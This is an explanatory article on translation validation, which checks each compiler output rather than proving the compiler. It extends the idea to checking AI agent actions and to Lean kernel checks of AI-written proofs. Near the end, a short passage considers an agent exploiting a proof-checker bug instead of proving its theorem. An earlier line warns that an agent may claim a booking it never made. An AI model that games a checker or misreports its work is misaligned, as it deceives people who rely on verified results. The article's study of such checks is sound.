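# Checking each action of an AI agent instead of verifying the agent

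## What does it mean to check the output instead of the system that made it?

Translation validation is a technique for checking that a compiler has translated a program correctly. A compiler is software that turns a program in one language into an equivalent program in another, usually from a language people write to one a machine runs, and compilers have bugs like other software. After every run of the compiler, a separate tool compares the original program with the compiled one and tries to prove that the compiled program correctly implements the original. This is an alternative to proving once that the compiler handles every possible program correctly. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced the method in *Translation Validation* (1998), as part of a European project on safety-critical embedded software.

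The same approach is available, in principle, for AI agents. An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, booking flights and paying invoices. Nobody can prove that such a system behaves well on every task people might give it, but it may still be possible to check each action just before or after the agent takes it. Most people who build such checks do not call them translation validation, and the comparison has limits. But compilers are a good place to learn the logic, because every term has an exact meaning there.

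### Two different claims

Write x for an input, A for the system, A(x) for its output, and R(x, y) for the statement that y is a correct output for x. R is the *specification*, a precise statement of what counts as correct. Verifying the system means proving

> for every x: R(x, A(x)).

Checking a run means taking the one input x and the one output y at hand, and establishing

> R(x, y).

The claim about the run does not involve A, so it makes no difference whether y came from a careful program, a buggy one or a lucky guess. Namjoshi and Zuck introduce this idea in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* with the example of schoolchildren checking a subtraction by adding. To confirm that a − b = c, a child adds c and b and sees whether the sum is a, regardless of how they got c.

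Testing A on a sample of inputs yields a success rate, which describes A in general but does not show whether the next run will succeed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task, and so succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. These rates are useful to a company before it deploys the agent, but the customer cannot use them to find out which attempt went wrong. The outputs of agents also vary between runs on the same input, so a proof about the system would have to cover every output A(x) might produce, while a check on the output only has to cover the one the customer received.

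The program that does the checking, the *checker* (compiler researchers say *validator*), can of course be wrong too. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), sets out what one would want to prove about it. For a checker V, the theorem is

> for every x and y: if V accepts (x, y), then R(x, y).

A combined program runs the unproved compiler A, passes its output to V, and releases the output if V accepts it or reports an error if not. Leroy points out that this combination is itself a verified compiler, because whatever it releases is correct. This still requires a theorem about all inputs, but the theorem is about V, and nobody has to prove anything about A. The approach is worthwhile if V is smaller and simpler than A.

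### The five ingredients

Pnueli and colleagues list what a fully automatic version needs. The source program and the generated program must both have a meaning in one mathematical framework, so that they can be compared. "Correctly implements" also needs a definition in that framework, and they use *refinement*, which means that every observable behaviour of the generated program is one that the source program allows. The remaining requirements are a method for proving refinement, a tool called the analyser that applies the method without human help, and a rudimentary proof checker.

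The analyser looks for an argument that the two programs match, which may need elaborate heuristics, and writes any argument it finds as a detailed proof script. The proof checker only confirms the steps in the script, so it can be simple enough that a person could nearly verify it by reading it. Since a translation is accepted only if the checker confirms its proof, a bug in the analyser should lead to a missing proof rather than let a bad translation through. When the analyser fails to establish the match, it produces a counterexample, a scenario in which the generated code behaves differently from the source. This shows compiler developers where to look.

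### The MUX program

Their worked example is a small program called MUX. It is in SIGNAL, a language for systems that react continuously to their surroundings. A variable in SIGNAL does not keep its contents the way a variable in most languages does: it carries a value at certain instants and is absent at the others. MUX has an input FB, an output N, and a local variable ZN. Three statements define it, and all of them hold at once:

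- N equals FB when FB is present, and ZN − 1 when FB is absent.
- ZN equals the previous value of N, and starts at 1.
- FB is present exactly when ZN is 1 or less.

The program counts down. Given a 3, it outputs 3, 2, 1 and then takes its next input.

The C code that the compiler generates works quite differently. C variables are never absent, and C does one thing at a time. Here is the body of the loop, which runs forever (a flag that is always true is left out):

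```
      h2 = ZN <= 1;         // is a new input due?
      if (h2) read(FB);     // if so, fetch it
      if (h2) N = FB;       // start from the new input
      else    N = ZN - 1;   // or count down by one
      write(N);             // send out the number
l5:   ZN = N;               // keep it for the next pass
```

One instant of the SIGNAL program takes several steps in C, and in the middle of the loop the C variables hold a mix of old and new values that matches nothing in the source. Pnueli and colleagues therefore compare the two programs only when control reaches l5, before the last assignment. At that point N has its new value and ZN still has its old one, just as they do in one instant of the source. The one remaining mismatch is that after the program reads a 3, the C variable FB still holds the 3, while FB in the source has become absent. The comparison therefore treats FB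 as present only when the flag h2 is true.

| Visit to l5 | h2 | FB, N, ZN in C | FB, N, ZN in SIGNAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| 2 | false | 3, 2, 3 | absent, 2, 3 |
| 3 | false | 3, 1, 2 | absent, 1, 2 |
| 4 | true | 5, 5, 1 | 5, 5, 1 |
| 5 | false | 5, 4, 5 | absent, 4, 5 |

To get a proof rather than a test of five rows, Pnueli and colleagues define a mapping from states of the C program to states of the SIGNAL program. At l5 the mapping works as in the table, and everywhere else it makes all three signals absent. This is allowed because their model of the source may idle at any step, with every signal absent and its memory unchanged, so the intermediate steps in C correspond to idling. They must then show that every initial state of the C program maps to an initial state of the source, that every step the C program can take maps to a step the source allows,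 and that the mapping never changes an observable value except to mark it absent. It follows by induction that every execution of the loop, however long and whatever the inputs, corresponds to an execution of MUX.

The step condition would fail in some states that the C program can never reach, such as a state at l5 in which N is unrelated to FB or ZN. The proof excludes these states with an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. Part of the invariant for MUX is that at l5, N equals FB if h2 is true and ZN − 1 if h2 is false.

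Finding the mapping and the invariant is hard, and Pnueli and colleagues grant that no algorithm could do it for arbitrary pairs of programs. Their tool can do it for this compiler's output because the compiler always lays out its loops in the same order: compute the flags, read inputs, calculate outputs, write them, and update what the next pass needs. The tool therefore uses a good deal of knowledge about how the compiler arranges its code, though it does not assume that the compiler is right. A 1999 follow-up by Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel, also called *Translation Validation*, used much less of this knowledge, and one validator served two compilers from different organisations.

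Here, "checking a run" means checking a run of the compiler. The input x is a program, the output y is another program, and R(x, y) is a statement about everything y could do. So one successful validation of MUX covers infinitely many executions of the C loop.

### Why not prove the compiler?

Pnueli and colleagues give two reasons to check a compiler's output instead of verifying the compiler. Verification is extremely complex, and every change to the compiler, even a minor revision, means redoing the proof. Developers therefore have a strong motive to leave a verified compiler alone, which tends to freeze its design. In *VOC*, Zuck, Pnueli and colleagues (2003) extended the method to compilers that optimise more aggressively, and added that a compiler's owner may not want to show anyone its code.

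*Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (Rinard, 2026) provides evidence on how well the freezing argument holds now that machines write proofs. Rinard had a coding agent build the same three compiler optimisations twice. One version came with a proof that the optimisation is always correct. The other was unproved code that attached evidence to each result, for a proved checker to examine. The proved versions took between 7.6 and 19.9 times as much of the agent's working time. For the simplest optimisation, which removes code that can never run, the unproved version took 18 minutes, while the proved version took almost six hours and more than 4,000 lines of proof. The gap narrows to roughly a factor of four when work on the shared checker, which needs its own proofs, is included. Changes to a proved optimisation broke its proof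 and set off a chain of repairs. The freezing argument therefore still holds, but it is weaker, because Rinard considers full verification feasible for these three optimisations, though these are simple.

The argument is stronger for AI models, and somewhat different. The three obstacles that Zuck and colleagues name for compilers (size, constant revision, proprietary code) all apply to a commercial language model. But while someone could prove a compiler correct with great effort, nobody knows how to do this for a language model, and for most of what agents do, nobody has written down the R that the proof would have to establish. Models also change quickly. According to Anthropic, teams with good test suites can move to a new model within days. A theorem about the old model's weights would not apply to the new one. A check that refers only to x and y can be reused unchanged, and accepting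 an output means the same thing as before. The number of outputs it accepts may change, especially if someone tuned the check to the way the old model did things.

### What an acceptance is worth

A checker is *sound* if, given its stated assumptions, it never accepts an incorrect output. Accepting an incorrect output is a *false accept*, and rejecting a correct one is a *false reject*. Soundness rules out false accepts but doesn't limit false rejects, so a checker that rejects every output is sound. Similarly, Leroy notes that a compiler that reports an error on every program would count as verified, "although useless".

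A sound validator has to reject some correct translations, because whether two programs behave alike is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can answer correctly in every case. Pnueli and colleagues treat a counterexample as evidence that the compiler is faulty, but *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) treats counterexamples more cautiously. Its validator reports a proof, a counterexample, or a plain failure for everything else. Because it compares the two programs in a lower-level form, a counterexample does not always mean that the translation is wrong.

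The harm a false reject does depends on whether there is a fallback. When Rinard's compiler rejects an optimisation, it keeps the original code, so the program only runs slower than it could have. An agent often has no such fallback. If a checker refuses a legitimate payment, the bill stays unpaid. Whether a check is usable in practice therefore depends on its rate of false rejects, which has to be measured because a soundness proof doesn't establish it.

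A checker can make fewer false rejects without becoming more sophisticated if the system supplies a *witness*, or certificate, which is extra information that makes the output's correctness easy to check. Namjoshi and Zuck illustrate this with sorting. Confirming that a list is in order takes one pass. Confirming that it contains exactly the items of the original list is about as hard as sorting it again, unless the sorting program also reports where each item came from, in which case one more pass is enough. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the two possible answers need different witnesses. The problem is to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. If they can, the colouring is the witness. If they can't, the witness is a closed loop with an odd number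 of lines, because the colours would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible when the number is odd. The user doesn't need to know how the program found the loop, or why one always exists when the colouring fails. The user doesn't have to trust the witness either, since a bad one fails the check. The drawback is that a rejection can mean either that the output is wrong or that only the witness is.

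The *trusted base* is everything that must work as assumed for an acceptance to be valid. It is never empty. Leroy lists what his own proved compiler relies on: the formal definitions of the two languages, the parts not yet proved, the tools that turned the proved code into a running program, and the proof assistant. The definitions worry him most, because if the definition of C is wrong, even a flawless proof establishes the wrong thing. Pnueli and colleagues' 1998 paper contains a small example of this problem. Its mathematical model of the C loop replaces the instruction that writes N with a step that copies N to an auxiliary variable. If the compiler had omitted the write, the comparison at l5 would have given the same result, unless the step that builds the model caught the omission. The 1999 version counts an output as present only if the loop has written it during the current pass.

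A checker can also apply its specification correctly when the specification is not what people wanted. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem in a standard test, found a loophole in the airline's policy and a better solution for the user, but the test marked it as a failure. This is not a false reject by the definitions above, because the output did violate R as written. The fault was in R, so improving the checker would not have helped.

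### Actions, episodes and traces

Applying this idea to agents requires defining the output. Anthropic treats an agent as a model working together with its harness, the software that passes inputs to the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. An *action* is one operation that an agent asks to perform on the world outside it, such as a tool call, a command or a payment. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) treats the single action as the unit to check. Its rule, which would also suit a compiler researcher, is to trust an action based on the checkable evidence it carries, regardless of its origin.

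But agents usually take several actions, choosing each one after seeing the result of the last. An *episode* is everything an agent does on one task, from the request to the last action, and a *trace* is the recorded sequence of actions, and of states or events, in an episode. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of 262 papers, argues that an agent's whole course of behaviour needs validating, and that tests of the parts are necessary but do not validate the whole. In the notation used for compilers, y can be one payment or an entire trace, and the R that fits a payment will not usually fit a trace. It is harder to say what takes the place of x, the source program.

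Whichever output y one checks, it should not be the agent's own account of what it did. In Anthropic's example, an agent finishes by saying it has booked a flight, and the check should look for the reservation in the airline's database.

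## How well has this worked for compilers?

Translation validation has found dozens of bugs in widely used compilers, and the best validators can prove that most short functions were compiled correctly. They do worse on long functions, loops, and language features that nobody has modelled yet. A study by Eide and Regehr, cited in Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011), shows why such tools are needed. Eide and Regehr tested thirteen production C compilers, and all of them generated incorrect code for volatile variables (variables that something outside the program may read or change).

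### Working out what the compiler did

The 1998 method depended on a compiler that always laid out its loops in the same order. Optimising compilers rearrange code much more freely. In *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, Necula (2000) tried the method on GCC, the GNU C compiler, which rewrites a program in up to 13 passes. GCC can save its internal form of the program after each pass, so Necula's tool could compare each version with the next without any changes to GCC.

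The tool looks for a *simulation relation*. This is a list of pairs of places, one in each program, together with equations between the two programs' variables that must hold when both programs are at those places. Necula gives the example of a loop that stores g × i + 3 at position i of an array. To avoid the multiplication, the compiler keeps a running value r that starts at 3 and grows by g on every pass through the loop. The relation pairs the two loop bodies and includes the equation g × i + 3 = r. It holds at the start, when i is 0 and r is 3. If it holds on one pass, it also holds on the next, because

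> g × (i + 1) + 3 = (g × i + 3) + g = r + g.

This argument assumes that writing to the array never changes g. A C program can write past the end of an array and overwrite something else, but GCC ignores that possibility, and Necula's tool has to ignore it too or it would reject the optimisation. So when the tool accepts a translation, it is correct under the compiler's assumptions about C.

To find the relation, the tool follows both programs in parallel from their first instruction. It turns each stretch of code without branches into formulas for the final values, so renamed variables and harmless reorderings make no difference. At each branch in the source, it determines whether the compiler kept, reversed or removed the branch by scoring the similarity of the code on each side, using clues such as the order of function calls and the serial numbers that GCC attaches to instructions. Then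 it simplifies the equations that have to hold, using much the same algebra as the compiler, and reports an error if any remain. The scoring can be wrong, but a wrong guess about a branch tends to produce equations that the tool can't solve, which causes a false alarm.

Necula ran the tool while GCC compiled its own source code (5,909 functions) and the Linux kernel (2,627 functions). On GCC's own code, the tool failed to solve 0.01% of the equations for instruction scheduling and 0.1% for register allocation, but 3.2% for loop optimisations and 3.5% for the removal of repeated calculations. One unsolved equation raises an alarm about the whole function, so for some passes about 10% of functions had a false alarm. Checking a pass took about four times as long as running it. Necula also tested the tool on two known bugs in an older version of GCC. It flagged both, but for one it also raised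 three false alarms in a program of only 100 lines. Necula concluded that the false alarms had to be reduced before anyone would use the tool in practice.

### Other ways to get the witness

Necula's preferred solution was for compilers to report what they had done, which would remove the guesswork. Namjoshi and Zuck (2013), in *Witnessing Program Transformations*, work out what such a report should contain. In their scheme, each optimisation comes with a procedure that generates a witness on every run, and an independent checker examines it. One of their examples replaces calculations with their results:

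```
source                       optimised
x := 10                      x := 10
y := x*x                     y := 100
z := 2*x + 30                z := 50
if 3*z < y then y := y+1
           else y := y+2     y := 102
```

The optimised program no longer has the test. The witness justifies this by recording that x is 10, y is 100 and z is 50 when the source reaches the test, and that the variables have the same values in both programs. The checker can then confirm that 150 is not less than 100, so the source always takes the second branch. The optimiser already needed these values to remove the test, so it only has to write them down.

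Some optimisations delete instructions, so the original and optimised programs can't be matched step for step. Namjoshi and Zuck let one program wait while the other moves, as long as a counter goes down each time so that no wait lasts forever. They prove that for programs with deterministic steps, every correct transformation has a witness of this kind, once the programs also record their starting values. But someone who knows the optimiser's code has to write a witness generator for each optimisation. Their paper gives theorems and worked examples but no measurements. Rinard's experiment does provide measurements for the same idea, using unproved optimisations that attached evidence to each result.

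Dahiya and Bansal (2017), in *Black-box equivalence checking across compiler optimizations*, by contrast, used no information about the passes. Their tool compares the unoptimised machine code of a function with the fully optimised version. It identifies the entry, exit and loops of the optimised code, then searches the unoptimised code for paths that run under the same conditions. It guesses relations between the variables, keeps the ones it can prove, and backtracks if a match does not lead to a proof.

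They tested 26,007 pairs of functions, mostly from the SPEC benchmark programs, compiled by four compilers. The tool proved 74% of the pairs equivalent, with 76% at the usual optimisation level and 72% at a more aggressive one. It proved 97% of functions with up to 105 lines of assembly, and 90% of those with up to 345 lines. Most failures were timeouts after five hours. The overall rate is lower than Necula's, but Necula's tool checked one compiler pass at a time, while this one had to account for the combined effect of all the passes.

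The rules of C made a large difference to these results. The C standard leaves some operations undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, and compilers optimise by assuming that programs never perform them. When Dahiya and Bansal left one family of these assumptions out of their tool, its success rates on the programs they tried fell by 15% to 52%. The additional failures occurred because the tool was checking correct compiler output against a stricter specification than the C standard.

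### Alive2: a validator that developers use

LLVM is a compiler framework used for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages. Its optimisations work on a common internal language, which makes it a convenient target for a validator. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a validator for this language built on an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. The validator translates the original and optimised versions of a function into formulas, then uses the solver to find an input on which the optimised version does something the original could not. Such an input is a counterexample. If there is none, the optimised version is a refinement of the original.

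One bug that Alive2 found involved adding four 8-bit numbers, which can range from −128 to 127. LLVM can mark an addition as never overflowing this range. If a marked addition does overflow, the result is *poison*, which later optimisations may treat as any value. The optimiser changed a + b + c + d into (a + c) + (b + d), which lets the processor do two additions at once, but left the additions marked as never overflowing. Suppose a and c are 100, and b and d are −100. The original passes through 0, 100 and 0, all within range. The new version computes 100 + 100, which overflows. On most hardware the final answer would still be 0, so an ordinary test could miss the bug, but a later pass may rely on the mark, which is now false.

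Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's own unit tests, which LLVM almost always passes. Alive2 flagged 121 violations, 15 of which came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail when an outside tool intervenes. The team reported 47 new bugs, and developers had fixed 28 of them by publication.

Some of the problems were in the specification. The English manual for LLVM's internal language did not make clear how poison affects an instruction that chooses between two values. The manual could be read in at least five ways, and different parts of the compiler followed different readings, which led to wrong code in real programs. Lopes and colleagues had to get the developers to agree on a meaning before anyone could say which part was at fault. Their work led to eight corrections to the manual.

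The results were much weaker on whole applications. Lopes and colleagues compiled five programs with aggressive optimisation and checked the functions that the supported passes had changed, stopping each solver run after one minute:

| Program | Changed pairs | Proved correct | Found incorrect | Out of time or memory | Unsupported feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bzip2 | 2,200 | 333 | 10 | 735 | 1,125 |
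| gzip | 2,600 | 884 | 4 | 965 | 754 |
| oggenc | 1,800 | 440 | 4 | 660 | 663 |
| ph7 | 5,600 | 1,393 | 28 | 1,372 | 2,755 |
| SQLite | 12,200 | 2,314 | 38 | 2,202 | 7,543 |

Alive2 proved about 22% of the changed pairs. Slightly more than half contained something it did not support, such as a function pointer. Raising the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%.

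Alive2 also *unrolls* loops, replacing each one with a fixed number of copies of its body, and ignores executions that need more. Its acceptance doesn't cover those executions, so for loops it is not a sound checker in the sense defined earlier. A larger bound catches more bugs but causes more timeouts. To estimate how much Alive2 misses, Lopes and colleagues tested it on 36 randomly chosen bugs that other people had reported, and it caught 29. Of the seven it missed, one appears only after about 65,000 passes through a loop, one involves an infinite loop, and five were missed because of a simplification in how Alive2 models memory. The trusted base also includes the solver, and during the project the team found six bugs that could make it give wrong answers.

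LLVM developers now widely use Alive2 to vet new optimisations before accepting them, according to *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Alive2 still times out on difficult arithmetic and checks loops only up to a set number of iterations. It also needs a separate check for every size of integer, so a proof for 32-bit numbers doesn't cover 64-bit ones.

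### Proving the checker

The validators described so far have not themselves been proved correct. In *Formal verification of translation validators*, Tristan and Leroy (2008) proved validators correct for instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions so that the processor spends less time waiting. A scheduler chooses an order using heuristics about how long each instruction takes. A proof of the scheduler would have to cover those heuristics, but a validator only has to establish that the new order computes the same thing as the original.

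Tristan and Leroy wrote two validators. One is for list scheduling, which reorders instructions within a straight stretch of code, and the other is for trace scheduling, which can also move instructions across branches. They proved the theorem about V from the previous section for both validators, using the proof assistant Coq.

CompCert, the proved C compiler that Leroy leads, can combine both methods because either one yields a theorem about the code the compiler outputs. Its constant propagation, which replaces calculations with known results as in the example above, is proved correct directly. For scheduling, the validator is proved correct instead. The choice depends on whether the algorithm or the check is easier to prove. Validation also makes later changes easier. *Code Transformations to Increase Prepass Scheduling Opportunities in CompCert* (Fasse, 2021) added a step that renames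 registers to give a newer CompCert scheduler more freedom, and the existing validation method needed no changes.

### Using a language model to find the proof

Finding the proof is the hard part of translation validation, and language models are now good at it. But it matters whether the model also decides the result. In *Enhancing Translation Validation of Compiler Transformations with Large Language Models* (2024), a fine-tuned model predicts whether an optimisation is correct when Alive2 can't decide. These predictions may help developers choose where to look, but anyone who accepts an optimisation because of one has added the model to the trusted base.

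Liao and colleagues avoid this in their system, Trivet. Conventional code, rather than a model, reads the original and optimised versions of a function and writes the theorem to be proved in Lean, another proof assistant. It also outlines the proof, completes the routine cases and leaves gaps for the rest. For example, if the original function's behaviour is undefined on some input, the optimised one may do anything, so that case needs no further argument. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fills the gaps, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. In parallel, the model gets five attempts to propose a counterexample.

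Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof, determines whether either attempt has succeeded. Trivet also rejects a proof of correctness if it changes the theorem or the definitions, relies on non-standard axioms, or leaves a gap. The trusted base therefore excludes the model but includes the kernel, the code that writes the theorem, and the formal description of LLVM's language. Liao and colleagues had to extend that description for this purpose.

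In a test on 148 optimisations taken or adapted from LLVM's public repository, Trivet proved all 74 of the correct ones and refuted 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. The unresolved case replaces a loop that adds x to a total n times with the product x × n. This fails when n is 0 and x is poison, because the loop never uses x and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison. The model did not find this combination in its five attempts, so Trivet gave no verdict.

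Liao and colleagues also compared Trivet with Alive2 on 30 correct optimisations without loops, for integers of a fixed size. With a limit of two hours per optimisation, Trivet proved all 30 and Alive2 proved 20. The selection favours Trivet, because half of the 30 were cases that Alive2 could not finish within its usual ten seconds. Alive2 took less than a second on each of the other 15, while Trivet typically took almost eight minutes. But Trivet does have an advantage on hard arithmetic. For example, Alive2 could not confirm in two hours that dividing one 32-bit number by another, rounding down, and multiplying back never gives more than the original number. Trivet proved this in under six minutes.

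Trivet can also prove an optimisation for every integer size at once, and its loop proofs use induction, so they cover any number of passes. But it handles only simple loops that the optimiser has removed entirely, and it does not yet support memory operations or fractional numbers. Its success rate of over 99% is for small, selected rewrites, so it is not comparable with Alive2's 22% on whole applications. A proof for an optimisation without loops cost $1.47 on average. Without the prepared outline, the model solved fewer cases, and its proofs cost about nine times as much.

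### Why compilers suit this method

Translation validation works as well as it does partly because the input and the output are both programs, whose meaning a tool can turn into formulas. The work on Alive2 shows that this takes effort even for compilers, since the LLVM developers had to settle what some instructions meant. But a single correction to the LLVM manual then applied to every program.

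Correctness also depends only on the relation between the two programs, not on what the programmer wanted or whether the source program is any good. If the source program has a bug in its payroll calculation, a correct translation has the same bug. All the information the validator needs about the task is in the source program, which exists in full before the compiler starts.

Finally, a rejection does little harm when there is a fallback, as in Rinard's compiler. Tristan, Govereau and Morrisett (2011), in *Evaluating Value-Graph Translation Validation for LLVM*, built a version of LLVM's optimiser with such a fallback. It runs seven optimisations in sequence, then checks each function once by comparing the final version with the original. If the check fails, it restores the original function. On SQLite and a set of standard benchmark programs, the validator accepted about 80% of the optimised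 functions. Some of the rejections were clearly unnecessary. For instance, the length of a piece of text stayed the same throughout one loop, so LLVM moved the length calculation to before the loop. The validator rejected this change because it had no rule about the function that measures text.

The consequences of a rejection also explain why Alive2 makes the opposite tradeoff. Developers have to investigate each alarm by hand and would soon stop reading them if most were false. Lopes and colleagues therefore aimed for no false alarms and accepted that the tool would miss some bugs. When a counterexample depends on a language feature that Alive2 has only approximated, the tool lists the feature instead of reporting a bug.

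## What do proofs and programs written by AI show?

A language model can take the compiler's place in this arrangement whenever software can fully check what the model writes. This includes mathematical proofs in a formal language and programs that come with a proof of some stated property. In 2026 AI models proved several famous conjectures this way, and also proved that test programs for 123 software libraries cannot crash within certain limits. The checkers have been reliable, but people have had more trouble making sure that the statement a checker accepts is the one they care about.

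### How a kernel checks a proof

Lean, the proof assistant that Trivet uses, treats a proof as an object and the statement it proves as the object's type, much as 3 is an object of the type "whole number". Lean's kernel determines whether an object has the type its author gave it. Here is a complete theorem:

```
theorem small (A B : Prop) (h : A → B) (a : A) : B := h a
```

A and B are any two statements. Here `h` is a proof that A implies B, which in Lean is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and `a` is a proof of A. The theorem's conclusion is B, and its proof is `h a`, which applies `h` to `a`. The kernel checks that `h` needs a proof of A, that `a` is one, and that the result is a proof of B. It would reject `h h`, because `h` is not a proof of A. Long proofs consist of many such pieces. People and models write proofs in a more convenient form, which Lean expands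 into these pieces before the kernel checks them.

In compiler terms, the theorem's statement is the specification and the proof is a witness, so it doesn't matter how the author found the proof. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a model's invented nonsense therefore does no harm, since the checker rejects it and the agent has to try again. A better model finds proofs more often and for harder theorems, but an accepted proof is worth the same whichever model wrote it. This holds as long as the statement is the right one and the kernel has no flaw that a capable model could exploit.

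### Famous theorems

In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Waves can focus and become very intense, but according to the conjecture they never stay that way for long. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the model proved the conjecture in every dimension. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day, according to a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*). OpenAI published both versions.

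An expert has to follow the argument to judge the prose version, but anyone can run the Lean version through a kernel without knowing anything about waves. Two other results that OpenAI announced at the same time show this difference. One disproves the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm for certain logic problems must be, and it also has a Lean proof. The other is an existence proof in quantum physics, which OpenAI was relying on experts, including Nobel laureates, to review.

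OpenAI had met the same difficulty earlier in the year, when it tried a model on ten research problems and published the attempts as ordinary prose. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In early October it released a much larger collection of AI-written papers, only some of which had Lean versions. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a Lean version "could have issues". A kernel catches mistakes like the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three of the 722 papers within a day, as reported in Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

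Kernels can also check proofs far too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude turned the known proof into Lean in 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had written with Claude. Novaknown reports that nobody can yet explain why the argument works. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the early checks, agreed that nobody understands it but said he was more confident in it than in any other proof he had encountered. Alpöge and Claude worked on the new argument for about six weeks, and one independent checker went through the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

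### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, the Riemann hypothesis says that all zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals 0) have real part 1/2, apart from a known family of "trivial" ones. Suppose a Lean file instead states that every zero with real part greater than 1 has real part 1/2. The function has no zeros in that region, so the statement is true and fairly easy to prove. The kernel would accept the proof even if the file named the theorem "Riemann hypothesis", because the kernel doesn't check whether a theorem's name matches its statement.

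According to Novaknown, about 38 of the 290 Lean files in OpenAI's October collection did not state the theorem that their paper claimed. The proofs in those files could all be valid and still leave the papers' theorems unproved.

Even experts can rely too heavily on the existence of a Lean file. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses OpenAI's proof of a result in quantum information that he had left open in 2016. He presumed the proof was correct because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization", though he said he would need time to digest it. His presumption is reasonable, but someone still has to check that the statement in the Lean file matches the theorem in the paper.

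A Lean proof can also cover only part of what a paper claims. In December 2026 OpenAI published six papers about spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but differ from the ordinary sphere in their smooth structure, which determines what counts as a smooth curve or function. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and the Lean proof shows that one exists. The papers also claim that infinitely many exist. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that this claim is broader than the one Lean accepted.

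The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is easier to trust because Alpöge did not write it. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts had reviewed. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this statement with the one proved in Alpöge's library, and both found that the two statements matched. As a result, nobody has to search 17 million lines for a definition that someone has quietly changed.

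Comparison works only when a reviewed statement exists. Alpöge's release also contains theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function, and supplies its own statements of these theorems. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements clause by clause. Two of them apply only to zeros whose real part is greater than 0. Changing this condition to "at least 0" would make them false, because some Dirichlet L-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0.

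That slip would probably do little harm, since a sound kernel never accepts a proof of a false statement, and the author would notice that no proof could be found. An error that makes the statement too narrow is more dangerous, because it makes the theorem easier to prove and the checking process does not detect it. A person therefore has to read the statement, in this case about twenty lines, and the library definitions it uses.

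### Axioms, files and kernels

Anyone can add an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, to a Lean file. A file could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then prove it in one line. The kernel would accept this because the theorem follows from the axiom. This is easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the five main theorems in Alpöge's release depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which ordinary mathematics in Lean routinely uses.

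The files are another possible weak point. If someone had altered the local copy of Mathlib, its definition of the Riemann hypothesis might no longer be the one that experts reviewed. Sutherland therefore compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 from other libraries byte for byte with the official versions. Lean files can also run their own programs while Lean compiles them, and such a program can insert a theorem that the kernel hasn't checked into the compiled file. To rule this out, Sutherland used a tool that sends every compiled file through the kernel again, and all 175,187 passed.

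Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so Claude helped both to write the proof and to check it. This is less of a worry because, according to the Lean community blog, dozens of people compiled the library themselves and obtained the same exported proof file.

The remaining risk is a bug in the kernel. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that for many years people found very few bugs that could let a false theorem through. Then AI models became good at finding such bugs, and in 2026 there was a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel, in other checkers for Lean, and in other proof assistants. Some people began to wonder whether an agent with a hard theorem to prove might look for a kernel bug instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try this unless explicitly asked to. But the possibility limits Kleppmann's argument. If a kernel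 has an undiscovered flaw, a more capable model is more likely to find it, so how far an accepted proof can be trusted does depend on the model.

The usual protection is to export the finished proof and run it through several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they don't share a bug. A public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena now has 36 of them. Sutherland ran the Riemann proof through several, including lean4lean and nanoda, which is written in the programming language Rust. These checkers all implement the same logic, so running more of them guards against programming mistakes but would not reveal an inconsistency in the logic itself.

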